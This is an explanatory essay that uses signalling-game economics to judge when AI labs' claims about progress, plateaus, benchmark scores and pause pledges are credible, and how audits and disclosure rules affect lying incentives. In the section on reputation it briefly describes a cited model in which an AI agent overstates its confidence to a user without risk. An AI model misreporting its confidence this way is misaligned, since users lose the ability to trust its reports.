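# When reputation can make AI labs' statements and safety commitments credible

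## How an announcement can carry information

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. These labs often make public statements about their work. They report that progress has slowed or sped up, promise to stop training if a model becomes too dangerous, announce that they have held a model back, or warn that a model could do serious harm. Outsiders can seldom check these statements when they hear them, and they know that a lab may benefit from being believed even if its statement is false. For example, a warning about a model's power can advertise the model, and a promise of restraint can persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary.

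Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s with models called signalling games. One player, the sender, knows something that the other, the receiver, does not. The sender chooses a message, the receiver hears it and acts, and both care about what the receiver does. Whatever the sender alone knows about itself is its *type*, such as whether a worker is able or a lab is careful. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007), a survey of the field, traces the economic work back to Michael Spence's model of job applicants who use education to show their ability. In all these models, a message carries information to the extent that different types would send different messages, and the wording hardly matters.

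### Who speaks, who listens, and about what

A lab rarely has one audience. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) lists AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators as receivers who may each interpret the same signal differently. Investors are another audience. A plateau claim is a statement that a lab's models have stopped improving or are improving much more slowly. Investors who believe it may sell, a rival may relax, and a legislator may drop a bill. The lab may well want one audience to believe the claim and another to ignore it. The lecture slides *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025) describe a 1994 accounting model by Gigler in which a manager wants investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news, and ends up disclosing ranges instead of exact figures.

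*Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, which the AI policy researcher Brundage wrote before the US election of November 2024, lists what outsiders would have to believe with high confidence before they could regard a developer as no significant danger to third parties. They would have to believe that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or let thieves take its technology and do so. They would also have to believe that its reports about risks, precautions and the uses of its models are complete and accurate, that it has no present plan to harm anyone, and that if this changed, the signs would show early enough for others to act. Half of this list concerns the truth of the developer's own statements. Rivals also need to know whether such statements are true, because a company that cannot tell whether its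 competitors take precautions has a reason to take fewer itself. But proof is hard to supply, because the same general-purpose system can do harmless and harmful work, and the evidence that would settle the matter may expose trade secrets, private data or security arrangements.

Labs make statements about facts ("the new model scores no higher than the last"), intentions ("we will stop training if a model crosses this line") and past conduct ("we tested the model for two months before release"). *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) offers one test for claims of fact and adds a second for claims about intentions. A message is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. A message about intentions should also be *self-committing*, which means that once the listener believes it, the speaker has an incentive to do what it announced. The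 second test is necessary because a lab's intentions, unlike the facts it reports, can change after it states them. A lab may make a promise sincerely in March and find in October that keeping it has become too expensive. Past conduct cannot change either, and it usually leaves traces in logs, invoices and staff memories, so somebody may be able to check it later.

Two of Farrell and Rabin's examples show how much the second test matters. In a prisoner's dilemma, two partners choose high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the shirker gets 8. "I will put in high effort" fails both tests, because the speaker will shirk whatever the partner does, and wants the partner to work hard whatever she herself plans to do. In a stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one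 hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to believe it does best by keeping her word. It is not self-signalling, because a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits also prefers the other to hunt stag (8 against 7). The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk achieves nothing in this game. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of his argument but suspect that talk would help a good deal.

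The same reasoning applies to two rival labs, with caution in place of the hunters' effort. If each lab gains by racing whatever the other does, a mutual promise to slow down is worthless when it is only talk. If each would prefer to be careful as long as the other is, the promise is doubtful but not worthless, and the labs may benefit from talking. People who disagree about voluntary restraint among labs often disagree about which of these situations the labs are in.

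### The Bayes test

Suppose that labs come in two types. A careful lab would really pause when the stated condition arises, and a careless one would not. Outsiders start with a belief of 0.3 that a given lab is careful. A careful lab always promises to pause, and a careless lab makes the same promise with probability *m*. After hearing the promise, a listener who follows Bayes' rule should believe that the lab is careful with probability

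0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × *m*).

| *m*: chance that a careless lab promises | Share of all labs that promise | Belief after a promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

In the top row both types send the same message, which economists call *pooling*. The listener learns nothing from it, so their belief that the lab is careful stays at 0.3. In the bottom row the types send different messages, which is called *separating*, so the listener can tell which type the lab is. At *m* = 0.2 a careful lab is five times as likely as a careless one to make the promise, so hearing it raises the odds that the lab is careful from 3:7 to 15:7, a probability of 0.68.

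The document's length, the seniority of its signatories and the warmth of its language enter the formula only to the extent that a careless lab would find them harder to produce than a careful one would. Rosenstock makes the point without algebra, arguing that a declared commitment to ethical conduct signals ethical intent only if the companies that make such declarations actually behave better.

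Silence is also informative. Whenever *m* is below 1, a lab in this example that makes no promise must be careless, so the belief that it is careful drops to zero. At *m* = 0.2, belief rises to 0.68 for the 44 percent of labs that promise and falls to zero for the other 56 percent, so the average is still 0.3. A promise can raise one lab's standing only if its absence would have lowered another's, so no lab gains once all of them have published much the same pledge. In real cases, refusal is weaker evidence of carelessness, because a careful lab might refuse to sign a badly drafted condition. If careful labs promise only 80 percent of the time and *m* stays at 0.2, belief is 0.63 after a promise and about 0.10 after a refusal.

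Outsiders cannot observe *m*, so they have to infer it from what a careless lab stands to gain and lose by promising. If the lab loses nothing by promising and benefits from being trusted, it will promise every time, and the top row applies.

### What cheap talk can convey

*Cheap talk* is a message that the speaker gives up nothing to send, that binds no one, and that the listener cannot check on hearing it. Such talk can still carry information. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm that must put an applicant, Sally, into either a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the hard one, she tells the firm the truth and the firm believes her. If the hard job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from the same words. Her words are cheap talk in both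 cases, but only in the second would a less able Sally want the firm to be mistaken about her ability.

Talk can work where interests coincide. A lab that suspects a foreign intruder in its network and wants a government's help has good reason to describe the intrusion accurately, since a false description brings the wrong help. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, explains that when interests are fully shared, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything, and that when they are directly opposed, so that one side's gain is the other's loss, talk never changes what anyone gets. Even with shared interests, there is also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore everything and the speaker therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd between people who share a language and an interest, because listeners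 start from the literal meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

Labs and their listeners mostly have some interests in common and some opposed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this case. In the textbook version, which Jiang solves step by step, the truth is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Here *t* represents how capable a lab's new model is. The listener chooses an action *y*, such as how much to invest, and wants it to match the truth, so the listener's loss is (*y* − *t*)². The speaker wants the action to be somewhat higher than the truth warrants, so its loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)², where *b* is the speaker's bias, which both sides know.

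Precise statements cannot survive. If the listener took the reported number at face value, the speaker would add *b* to it. If the listener then subtracted *b*, the speaker would add it twice. What can survive is a vague statement, because a vague vocabulary leaves only large exaggerations, and a speaker with a modest bias does not want a large one. With two messages, "low" and "high", divided at a point *a*, the listener responds to each with the midpoint of its range: *a*/2 after "low" and (*a* + 1)/2 after "high". A speaker whose truth lies exactly at *a* must be indifferent between the two, which means that its preferred action, *a* + *b*, lies halfway between them. Solving for *a* gives

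*a* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

At a bias of 0.1, the dividing point between "low" and "high" is 0.3. "Low" leads to an action of 0.15 and "high" to one of 0.65. When the true value is 0.3, the speaker would like an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. When the true value is 0.2, the speaker would like 0.3. Even a speaker who doesn't care about honesty would then say "low", because "high" would overshoot by 0.35 and "low" falls short by only 0.15.

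With more messages, each range must be longer than the one before it by 4*b*, and *N* messages fit between 0 and 1 only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. At a bias of 0.1, this expression equals 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so at most two fit. At most three fit at a bias of 0.05, and seven at 0.01. At 0.25 or more, the dividing point reaches zero and no informative message is possible. In their 2021 *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori found and fixed errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem still holds.

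At a bias of 0.1, having two messages rather than none cuts the listener's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. The speaker also benefits, because its average loss is that same error plus *b*². Before it learns the truth, then, a biased speaker would like to be able to say more and be believed, but it can't because it will be tempted to misreport the truth once it knows it.

The two messages also differ in precision. When the speaker's bias is upward, "low" means the truth is in the bottom 0.3 of the scale, while "high" means it is somewhere in the remaining 0.7, so the statement against the speaker's interest is more precise. A lab that wants a regulator to think its models are weaker than they are has a downward bias. The dividing point then moves to 0.7, and "high" becomes the more precise message. Anyone who hears a lab describe its own progress should therefore first ask which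 way the lab would like to mislead that particular audience. Often the audience does not know. Jiang reports a related result by Morgan and Stocken (2003) about stock analysts. When investors are unsure whether an analyst's interests agree with theirs, bad news can be credible where good news cannot.

Nobody has measured a lab's bias on a scale from 0 to 1, and the exact cut-offs are specific to the uniform example. But under the much broader assumptions that Crawford and Sobel made, it still holds that a speaker can credibly convey more precise information when its interests are closer to the listener's.

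A comparison can sometimes be credible when an absolute claim would not be. Wolitzky presents an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. Praise of a single good would not be credible, but the seller has no reason to misreport which of the two is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A lab might likewise be credible when it says which of its two models is the better buy. Wolitzky cautions that these equilibria require the speaker to be exactly indifferent between its messages, so a slight preference for selling one good over the other might upset them.

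### Costly signals

In Spence's model, an employer would pay more for able job applicants but cannot tell who they are. Applicants cannot convince the employer by saying they are able, because everyone would say so. Education can reveal ability if it is harder for the less able. Able applicants then get just enough education that the others would rather accept the lower wage than match them. Education need not teach anything useful for this to work, but the difference in difficulty is essential. Sobel states it as a formal condition on types of sender: if a lower type would be just willing to send a stronger signal in return for better treatment, a higher type must strictly prefer to send it.

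Suppose full public trust is worth 10 to any lab, and partial trust is worth proportionally less. A careful lab loses 2 for each month it delays releasing a model, since it would have spent some of that month on safety tests anyway, while a careless lab loses 5. A careless lab would not delay two months or more to win full trust, because it would lose at least as much as it gained. A careful lab would accept a delay of up to five months, so a two-month delay separates them. If both labs lost 2 per month, no delay, however long, would separate them. A sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of sincerity unless there is reason to think an insincere lab would have lost more, or gained less, by making it.

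The careful lab in this example gives up 4 to prove that it is careful, and ends with 6 instead of 10. Sobel notes that this kind of waste is typical, since in the standard model every type but the lowest does worse than it would if the receiver could see the truth. He also notes that, oddly, the separating outcome does not depend on how common the bad types are. Suppose outsiders already believe with probability 0.9 that the lab is careful. Without any delay, it enjoys trust worth 9, more than the 6 it would keep after proving itself, so pooling is the more plausible outcome. At a starting belief of 0.3, it would get only 3 without the delay, so it does better by delaying. Labs that are already widely trusted therefore have the least reason to give anything up to show that they deserve it.

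### Evidence that a lab can withhold but not fake

A lab can also show its listeners evidence. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) sorts most of the theory of direct communication into two approaches. One is Crawford and Sobel's, and the other, which began with Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), assumes that speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Economists call this second approach *verifiable disclosure*. As Wolitzky describes it, the formal difference is that the messages available to the speaker depend on the truth. For example, any lab can claim it scored 0.8 on a test, but it can produce the record only if it did.

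Grossman and Milgrom found that under these conditions the evidence tends to come out in full even if no law requires it. Suppose that every lab has run the same safety test, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that every lab wants outsiders to think its score is high. If all the labs keep quiet, outsiders assume the average, 0.5, so labs that scored above 0.5 gain by publishing. Outsiders then know that a silent lab scored below 0.5, and they assume 0.25. Labs between 0.25 and 0.5 then publish as well, the assumption about the rest falls to 0.125, and this continues until only the worst lab has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. It doesn't require goodwill from the labs, but it does require outsiders to treat silence as bad news, and real outsiders may not be that sceptical. Farrell and Rabin remark that people question one another's statements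 less than game theory suggests they should.

The unravelling can stop before the lowest-scoring labs publish. One reason is that publishing the record may give away secrets. If those secrets are worth 0.1 on the same scale, labs that scored below 0.2 stay quiet. Brundage's worry about intellectual property and security suggests that such losses are real. Another reason is that audiences may disagree about which result is good. Sobel notes that full revelation depends on a shared ranking from worse to better, which is missing when a lab wants to look strong to investors and harmless to regulators.

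Some facts can be proved in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she has a certain level of skill by playing, but she can't prove that she has no more, since she might be playing badly on purpose. Similarly, a lab can demonstrate that its model does something but has no equally simple way to show that it has nothing better. Genuine evidence can also be about the wrong model. Brundage mentions that a lab might deceive outside auditors through its choice of which model to show them.

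A deeper obstacle arises when listeners do not know whether the speaker has any evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. One of his answers was that investors cannot be sure the manager knows anything, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Similarly, a lab that withholds a bad test result can pass for one that never ran the test.

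If only half of the labs in the earlier example ran the test, and outsiders cannot tell which, silence no longer proves that a lab scored poorly. Labs with poor scores can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for labs that have no score. Only labs that score above a cut-off of √2 − 1, or about 0.41, publish their results, and outsiders assume a score of 0.41 for any silent lab. About 29 percent of the silent labs are withholding a poor score. If nine labs in ten ran the test, the cut-off drops to 0.24, and it reaches zero only when everyone knows that every lab has a score.

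This gives a lab a reason to stay vague about which tests it has run, whatever the results. An auditor who confirmed that the test took place, even without seeing the score, would remove the lab's excuse for silence and restart the unravelling. A rule requiring every lab to run the test would have the same effect.

### Future trust, present cost and outside checking

Everything that makes a lab's words credible works by giving a careless lab a reason not to use them, which in the Bayes test means a lower *m*. The reasons fit into one line. Let *G* be what a careless lab gains if people believe a false statement, *c* the cost that comes with making it, *p* the chance that outsiders find out, and *L* what the lab then loses, mostly in future trust. It will make the statement if

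*G* > *c* + *p* × *L*.

With *G* = 10, *L* = 40 and no present cost (*c* = 0), the lab lies unless the chance of discovery is at least 25 percent. A present cost of 4 lowers that threshold to 15 percent. If outsiders can never find out, *p* is zero and the size of *L* makes no difference, so a lab with a strong reputation is no more credible than a lab with none.

Future trust depends on reputation, which is the listener's belief about the speaker's type, revised after each act the listener observes. A lab that expects to make many more announcements therefore has more to lose from a false one. But a good reputation can also protect a speaker who lies. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an AI agent, not a lab, that tells a user how confident it is before she decides whether to give it a task. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If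 the user assumed the agent was honest, she would blame each failure on bad luck, so the agent could overstate its confidence without risk. A lab whose forecasts always err in its favor can benefit in the same way, as long as listeners cannot tell whether its errors are honest.

Outside checking raises *p*, and if it produces evidence that nobody can fake, it rules out some false statements entirely. The checker could be an auditor, a rival with its own measurements, or a court, which can add a fine to *L*. It could also be an employee. Brundage proposes a worldwide system of rewards for people who expose false claims about AI development, modelled on the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays to whistleblowers. He says the system would ideally pay out rarely, because developers would know that they could not get away with a false claim for long.

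## Claims that progress has stalled or sped up

No frontier lab appears to have announced that its own models have stopped improving, though executives have conceded that some methods yield less than they used to, and critics have often predicted a plateau. A lab could have good reasons to make such an announcement, whether or not it was true.

### A plateau claim addressed to a rival

Suppose a lab tells its closest rival that its latest training run brought no improvement. If the rival believes this, it feels less pressure to hurry and may spend a few extra months on testing or on cheaper products. That delay helps a lab that has stalled, because it needs time to find a new method. It also helps a lab that is still improving, because its lead grows. If the delay is worth 10 to either kind of lab and making the claim carries no penalty, both kinds will make it every time (pooling). A rival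 that gave the lab a 20 percent chance of having stalled should therefore still give it 20 percent after hearing the claim. The claim fails Farrell and Rabin's test for claims of fact, because the lab wants the rival to believe it whether or not it is true.

This assumes that a rival slows down when it thinks the other lab has stalled, but whether it does depends on the state of the race. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a rival that decides whether to bring its next research investment forward. News that the other lab has advanced gives the rival more reason to hurry if it can still catch up, and less if it can't. A lab with an insurmountable lead would therefore rather exaggerate its progress, and claiming a plateau might bring back competitors that had given up. This changes which lie the lab prefers but doesn't make its statements more informative.

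Labs react to news about others' progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of launching a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. If a rumor can redirect researchers that quickly, a lab may gain a good deal by misleading its rivals.

### When investors hear the same words

A lab can rarely speak to a rival without investors hearing about it. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, study a speaker who knows which of two states is true and talks to two listeners. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants to match her action to the truth. In each state, the speaker's incentive to be honest with a listener is what it gets if she believes the truth minus what it gets if she believes the opposite. What it tells her in private is credible if this incentive is not negative in either state,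 while what it says in public is credible if the sum of its incentives for the two listeners is not negative in either state.

The numbers below, invented for illustration, apply this to a lab that talks to investors and a rival.

| True state of the lab | Incentive to be honest with investors | Incentive to be honest with the rival | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still improving | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| Stalled, with plenty of cash | −3 | +5 | +2 |
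| Stalled, and short of cash | −6 | +4 | −2 |

If the lab has plenty of cash, the first two rows apply. In private, it would always tell investors that it was improving and always tell the rival that it had stalled, so both would ignore it. In public, it tells the truth in both states, because it cares more about impressing investors when it is improving and more about calming the rival when it has stalled. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. If the lab would be short of cash after stalling, the third row replaces the second. The lab then announces progress whether or not it has stalled, so nobody learns anything from the announcement.

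The third row is probably closer to the position of OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend on outside money and would need it most when the news was worst. Mutual discipline also requires that the value to the lab of each audience's belief depend on the true state. If investors' confidence were always worth 6 and the rival's complacency always worth 4, the lab would claim progress in both states. Legislators can create the opposite incentive, because a strict bill gives a lab a reason to make progress look slow.

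Who else is listening can also affect whether a claim is credible. In an example from Farrell and Gibbons, a firm can talk credibly to the capital market in private, but a potential competitor would ignore anything it said in private, because the firm always wants to keep the competitor out. When the firm speaks in public, the competitor can learn something if the capital market matters more to the firm. If the competitor matters more, the firm loses its credibility with the capital market too. A lab's claim that progress has plateaued might therefore be credible in a prospectus even if it wouldn't be in a private conversation with a rival.

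A lab may prefer to say nothing. Suppose that investors keep funding it unless they hear bad news, and that the rival keeps to its planned pace unless it hears of an advance. A lab with plenty of cash then gets 2 by speaking honestly, whether it is improving or stalled. By staying silent, it gets 6 if it is improving and 5 if it is stalled. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss in the same position, who wants both candidates for a promotion to stay with the firm and so refuses to say which will get it. This may be one reason labs rarely describe their overall rate of progress in terms that could turn out to be wrong.

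In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov also found that a second audience matters in a controlled experiment, where people played one sender and one or more receivers. Adding another receiver changed the communication between a sender and a receiver. Senders conveyed more information in games with a truthful equilibrium than in games where the only equilibrium was babbling, meaning that messages carry no information.

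### Showing progress to discourage a rival

Claims of progress have an advantage over claims of a plateau, because a lab can often prove them. Economists have studied when a firm in a research race would want to prove its progress. Ding, Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure in R&D Races*, study milestones that show both that the goal is feasible, which encourages a rival, and that the firm's lead has grown, which discourages the rival. Firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

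An earlier version of the first of these papers, Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, shows how this works. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each chooses its effort, defined as the rate at which it can expect a breakthrough, and the cost rises with the square of the effort. As a benchmark, Kocourek solves the case in which both firms can see each other's progress. With the prize and the cost parameter set to 1 and no discounting, his equations give these efforts:

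| Breakthroughs the firm has | Effort if the rival has none | Effort if the rival has one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| One | 0.38 | 0.67 |

A firm that has fallen behind cuts its effort by almost a third, while a firm that learns its rival has caught up works much harder. How rivals respond to news of a breakthrough therefore depends on whether they are now behind or level.

Kocourek then assumes that firms can't see each other's progress, but that a firm can prove a breakthrough without giving away the technology, as when a manufacturer publishes a video of a working prototype. If breakthroughs take a long time, a successful firm reveals its own at once, because its rival has probably made none and will be discouraged. If breakthroughs are easy, firms never reveal them, because the rival will soon catch up and then work harder. If the difficulty is in between, firms randomize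 between revealing and hiding a breakthrough. Once one firm has revealed a breakthrough, the other never reveals its own.

Drug companies fit the pattern, and their clinical trials make progress unusually visible. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) finds that announcements of interim success by strong competitors deterred research spending, while those by weak competitors encouraged it. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, adds that disclosure can lead a rival to quit the race by showing the leader's commitment to the project, even though the published results help the rival. But Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can discourage disclosure. If AI labs expect an enormous prize for being first, they may keep their best results to themselves.

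None of this helps a lab that has stalled. In Kocourek's model, a firm can prove that it has made a breakthrough but can't credibly prove that it hasn't. A firm may also not want to reveal that it has stalled. Kocourek describes a model by Akcigit and Liu (2015) in which a firm that discovers a dead end keeps quiet so that its rival will keep wasting money on it. A lab whose training method had stopped working might likewise keep quiet so that its competitors have to find that out at their own expense.

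### The dispute over a wall

In late 2024, labs and their critics argued publicly about whether AI progress had plateaued. In November the technology news site The Information reported that Orion, a model OpenAI was developing, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left to start the rival lab Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that there was no wall. In December Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that progress would get harder because the easy gains had already been made.

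Altman's denial carried almost no information, since a lab that relies on investors would have issued it whether or not it was true. Sutskever was criticizing a method his former employer depended on, and he had a new company to promote. Pichai's remark deserves more weight because it went against Google's interest with investors, although the concession was mild and Google can pay for much of its AI work from its own profits.

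The Bayes test shows how much a statement against interest can convey. Suppose that a lab has a 20 percent chance of having stalled, that a stalled lab admits it 10 percent of the time, and that an improving lab falsely claims a plateau 1 percent of the time because investors would punish it. An admission then raises the probability of a stall from 20 to 71 percent, while silence lowers it only to about 19 percent. If improving labs stood to gain enough from a rival relaxing that they also claimed a plateau 10 percent of the time, the claim would leave the probability at 20 percent. The listener therefore has to consider the speaker's combined interests across all its audiences before deciding that a statement is against its interest.

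Measurements from outside the labs eventually settled whether progress had stopped. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 METR reported that leading models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off, to METR's results for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on June 6, 2025.

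They also offered an explanation, modeling ability as the product of two technologies that each follow a sigmoid curve: the base model, and the training in step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. When one levels off, a newer one can keep overall ability rising at what looks like an exponential rate. They estimated that the base model's growth began to slow in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own inflection point in June 2026. If this is right, Sutskever and Altman could both have been correct, since pre-training could have slowed while the models as a whole kept improving.

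On the data it was fitted to, the sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison is biased toward the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues minimized the error in the horizon itself, while METR minimized the error in its logarithm, and because the sigmoid has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair, call continued exponential growth plausible, and present their work as an alternative, not a definitive rebuttal. Their more elaborate model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until about July 2026.

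The forecasts have now diverged, and growth has continued. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. Doubling every seven months would have given only about 7 hours. The simple sigmoid had its inflection point in June 2025. A sigmoid is at half its maximum at that point, so the curve implied a ceiling of twice its June 2025 horizon, or no more than a few hours.

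The plateau forecast was wrong, but Ge and colleagues were right that the public data available in February 2026 fit both a curve that was about to flatten and one that was not. If a lab had announced a plateau that month, nobody could have refuted it from public measurements.

Claims of acceleration need the same scrutiny. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now produced most of the leading AI companies' software. He expected that another year or two of the scaling laws, which relate computing power to ability, would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He also called for compulsory outside testing of the largest models and for a government power to block their release. The essay could serve Anthropic's interests, even though asking for rules that could block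 its own products seems to go against them. Forecasts of rapid progress attract investors, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. A lab with private doubts about acceleration might therefore have published the same essay. METR's measurements are better evidence, and they point in the same direction as Amodei's claims.

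Labs write system cards, which describe their tests of a new model, for different readers and with different incentives. If a card made more cautious claims about acceleration than the chief executive's essays, those claims would be more credible because they would go against the lab's interest in impressing investors. They would be less convincing if admitting to acceleration would require the lab to adopt more expensive safeguards.

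### Scores that outsiders can repeat

A benchmark score is a narrower claim of progress, and anyone with access to the model can check it. The research group Epoch AI compared the scores labs reported on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with those from its own standardized runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Epoch AI's standard error |
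|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI tested whether each model's reported score differed from the score Epoch AI measured by more than chance would explain. None did, and every p-value was above 0.3. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

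The test would detect only large exaggerations. With these standard errors, a reported score would have to be about 4 points too high for Grok 4, or 6 points for Opus 4.1, to differ significantly from Epoch AI's. Six of the seven lab-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1.0, so chance could explain the gap. The comparison therefore rules out gross inflation on this benchmark, but not the small advantage a lab might get by choosing favorable test settings.

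A lab can also report an accurate score that gives a misleading impression of progress. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) presents a formal model in which developers know the underlying quality of their AI models and can pay for extra training aimed at a particular benchmark. Rewards depend on rank, so a developer just behind a competitor has a strong reason to train a little more and overtake it. The paper proves that current benchmarks generally have no stable outcome in which every developer is content with how much of this training it has done. A lab could keep raising its scores this way for some time after its models had stopped improving overall.

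As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose that the evaluator train every model on the same small amount of benchmark-specific data before testing it. Any extra training a developer does for the benchmark then adds little. In a case study, after 3,000 training steps by the evaluator, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. They prove that, under mild conditions, the only stable outcome is then that developers do no extra training for the benchmark and the scores rank the models by underlying quality.

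### How likely discovery must be

Epoch AI's result is what we would expect if labs weigh the gain from a lie against the chance of exposure. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, a lie stopped being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached 0.25. When a lab inflates a released model's score by a wide margin, anyone who reruns the test can find out within days, so the chance of exposure is probably well above 0.25.

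Discovery often takes longer, and a loss in the future weighs less than a gain today. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to today's. If the loss *L* comes *n* quarters after the gain *G*, and the discount factor per quarter is *δ*, the lie stops paying when the probability of discovery exceeds

*G* / (*δ*ⁿ × *L*).

At a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, a loss of 40 that comes four quarters later is worth 40 × 0.656, or about 26, today. This raises the probability of discovery needed to deter the lie from 0.25 to 0.38. With a delay of eight quarters, it is 0.58. From fourteen quarters on, it is above 1, so even certain discovery would not deter the lie.

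Outsiders may have several opportunities to discover a lie. Suppose they have the same chance of exposing it in each of the next four quarters and no chance after that. The lab then does better by being honest if that chance is above about 9 percent per quarter. Modest but regular checks can therefore deter a lab from lying as well as a single, more thorough check.

A lab may also lose little if its false plateau claim is discovered. Investors value a lab less when they discover that it exaggerated its progress, but more when they discover that it hid an advance. Rivals and legislators will resent the deception, and investors who sold their shares too cheaply may sue, but the lab's other backers may be pleased. If the loss is 15 instead of 40, immediate discovery must have a probability of at least 0.67 to deter the claim. If discovery comes four quarters later, the loss is worth less than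 10 today, and even certain discovery would not deter the claim.

### The model that outsiders never see

A lab can prove an advance with a single demonstration, but to prove a plateau it has to show that none of its models, including those still in training, is better than the ones outsiders know about. A weak test result doesn't prove this, because a capable model can also score poorly.

Suppose a lab has 20 internal models and one of them is far better than anything it has released. An auditor who tests five at random has a 25 percent chance of finding it. That just meets the threshold for immediate discovery but falls short of the 38 percent needed if the loss comes a year later. If the lab draws up the list of models and leaves the best one off, the auditor has no chance of finding it, however many listed models they test. The auditor needs independent evidence of which models exist,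 such as records of how the lab has used its computing power, and getting it requires much more access than a demonstration does.

A false plateau claim also becomes harder to disprove as time passes. If the lab releases a much better model nine months later, it can say that the plateau was real and that a new idea ended it. Outsiders would need dated internal records to show that the model already existed when the lab made the claim.

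This secrecy makes it harder for labs to restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is great enough, the leader can profit by pausing until safety research catches up. But if internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm that secretly keeps going can build a lead before its rival can respond, and the longer they stay hidden, the more tempting this becomes. The rival cannot rely on an assurance that the other firm has stalled, because a firm secretly racing ahead would give the same assurance.

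## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

A lab that suspects its rivals of racing ahead in secret has little reason to stop on its own. Anthropic nevertheless made a pause pledge in September 2023, a promise to stop training or release if a stated condition arises. It revised the pledge several times and dropped most of it in February 2026, without having paused under it.

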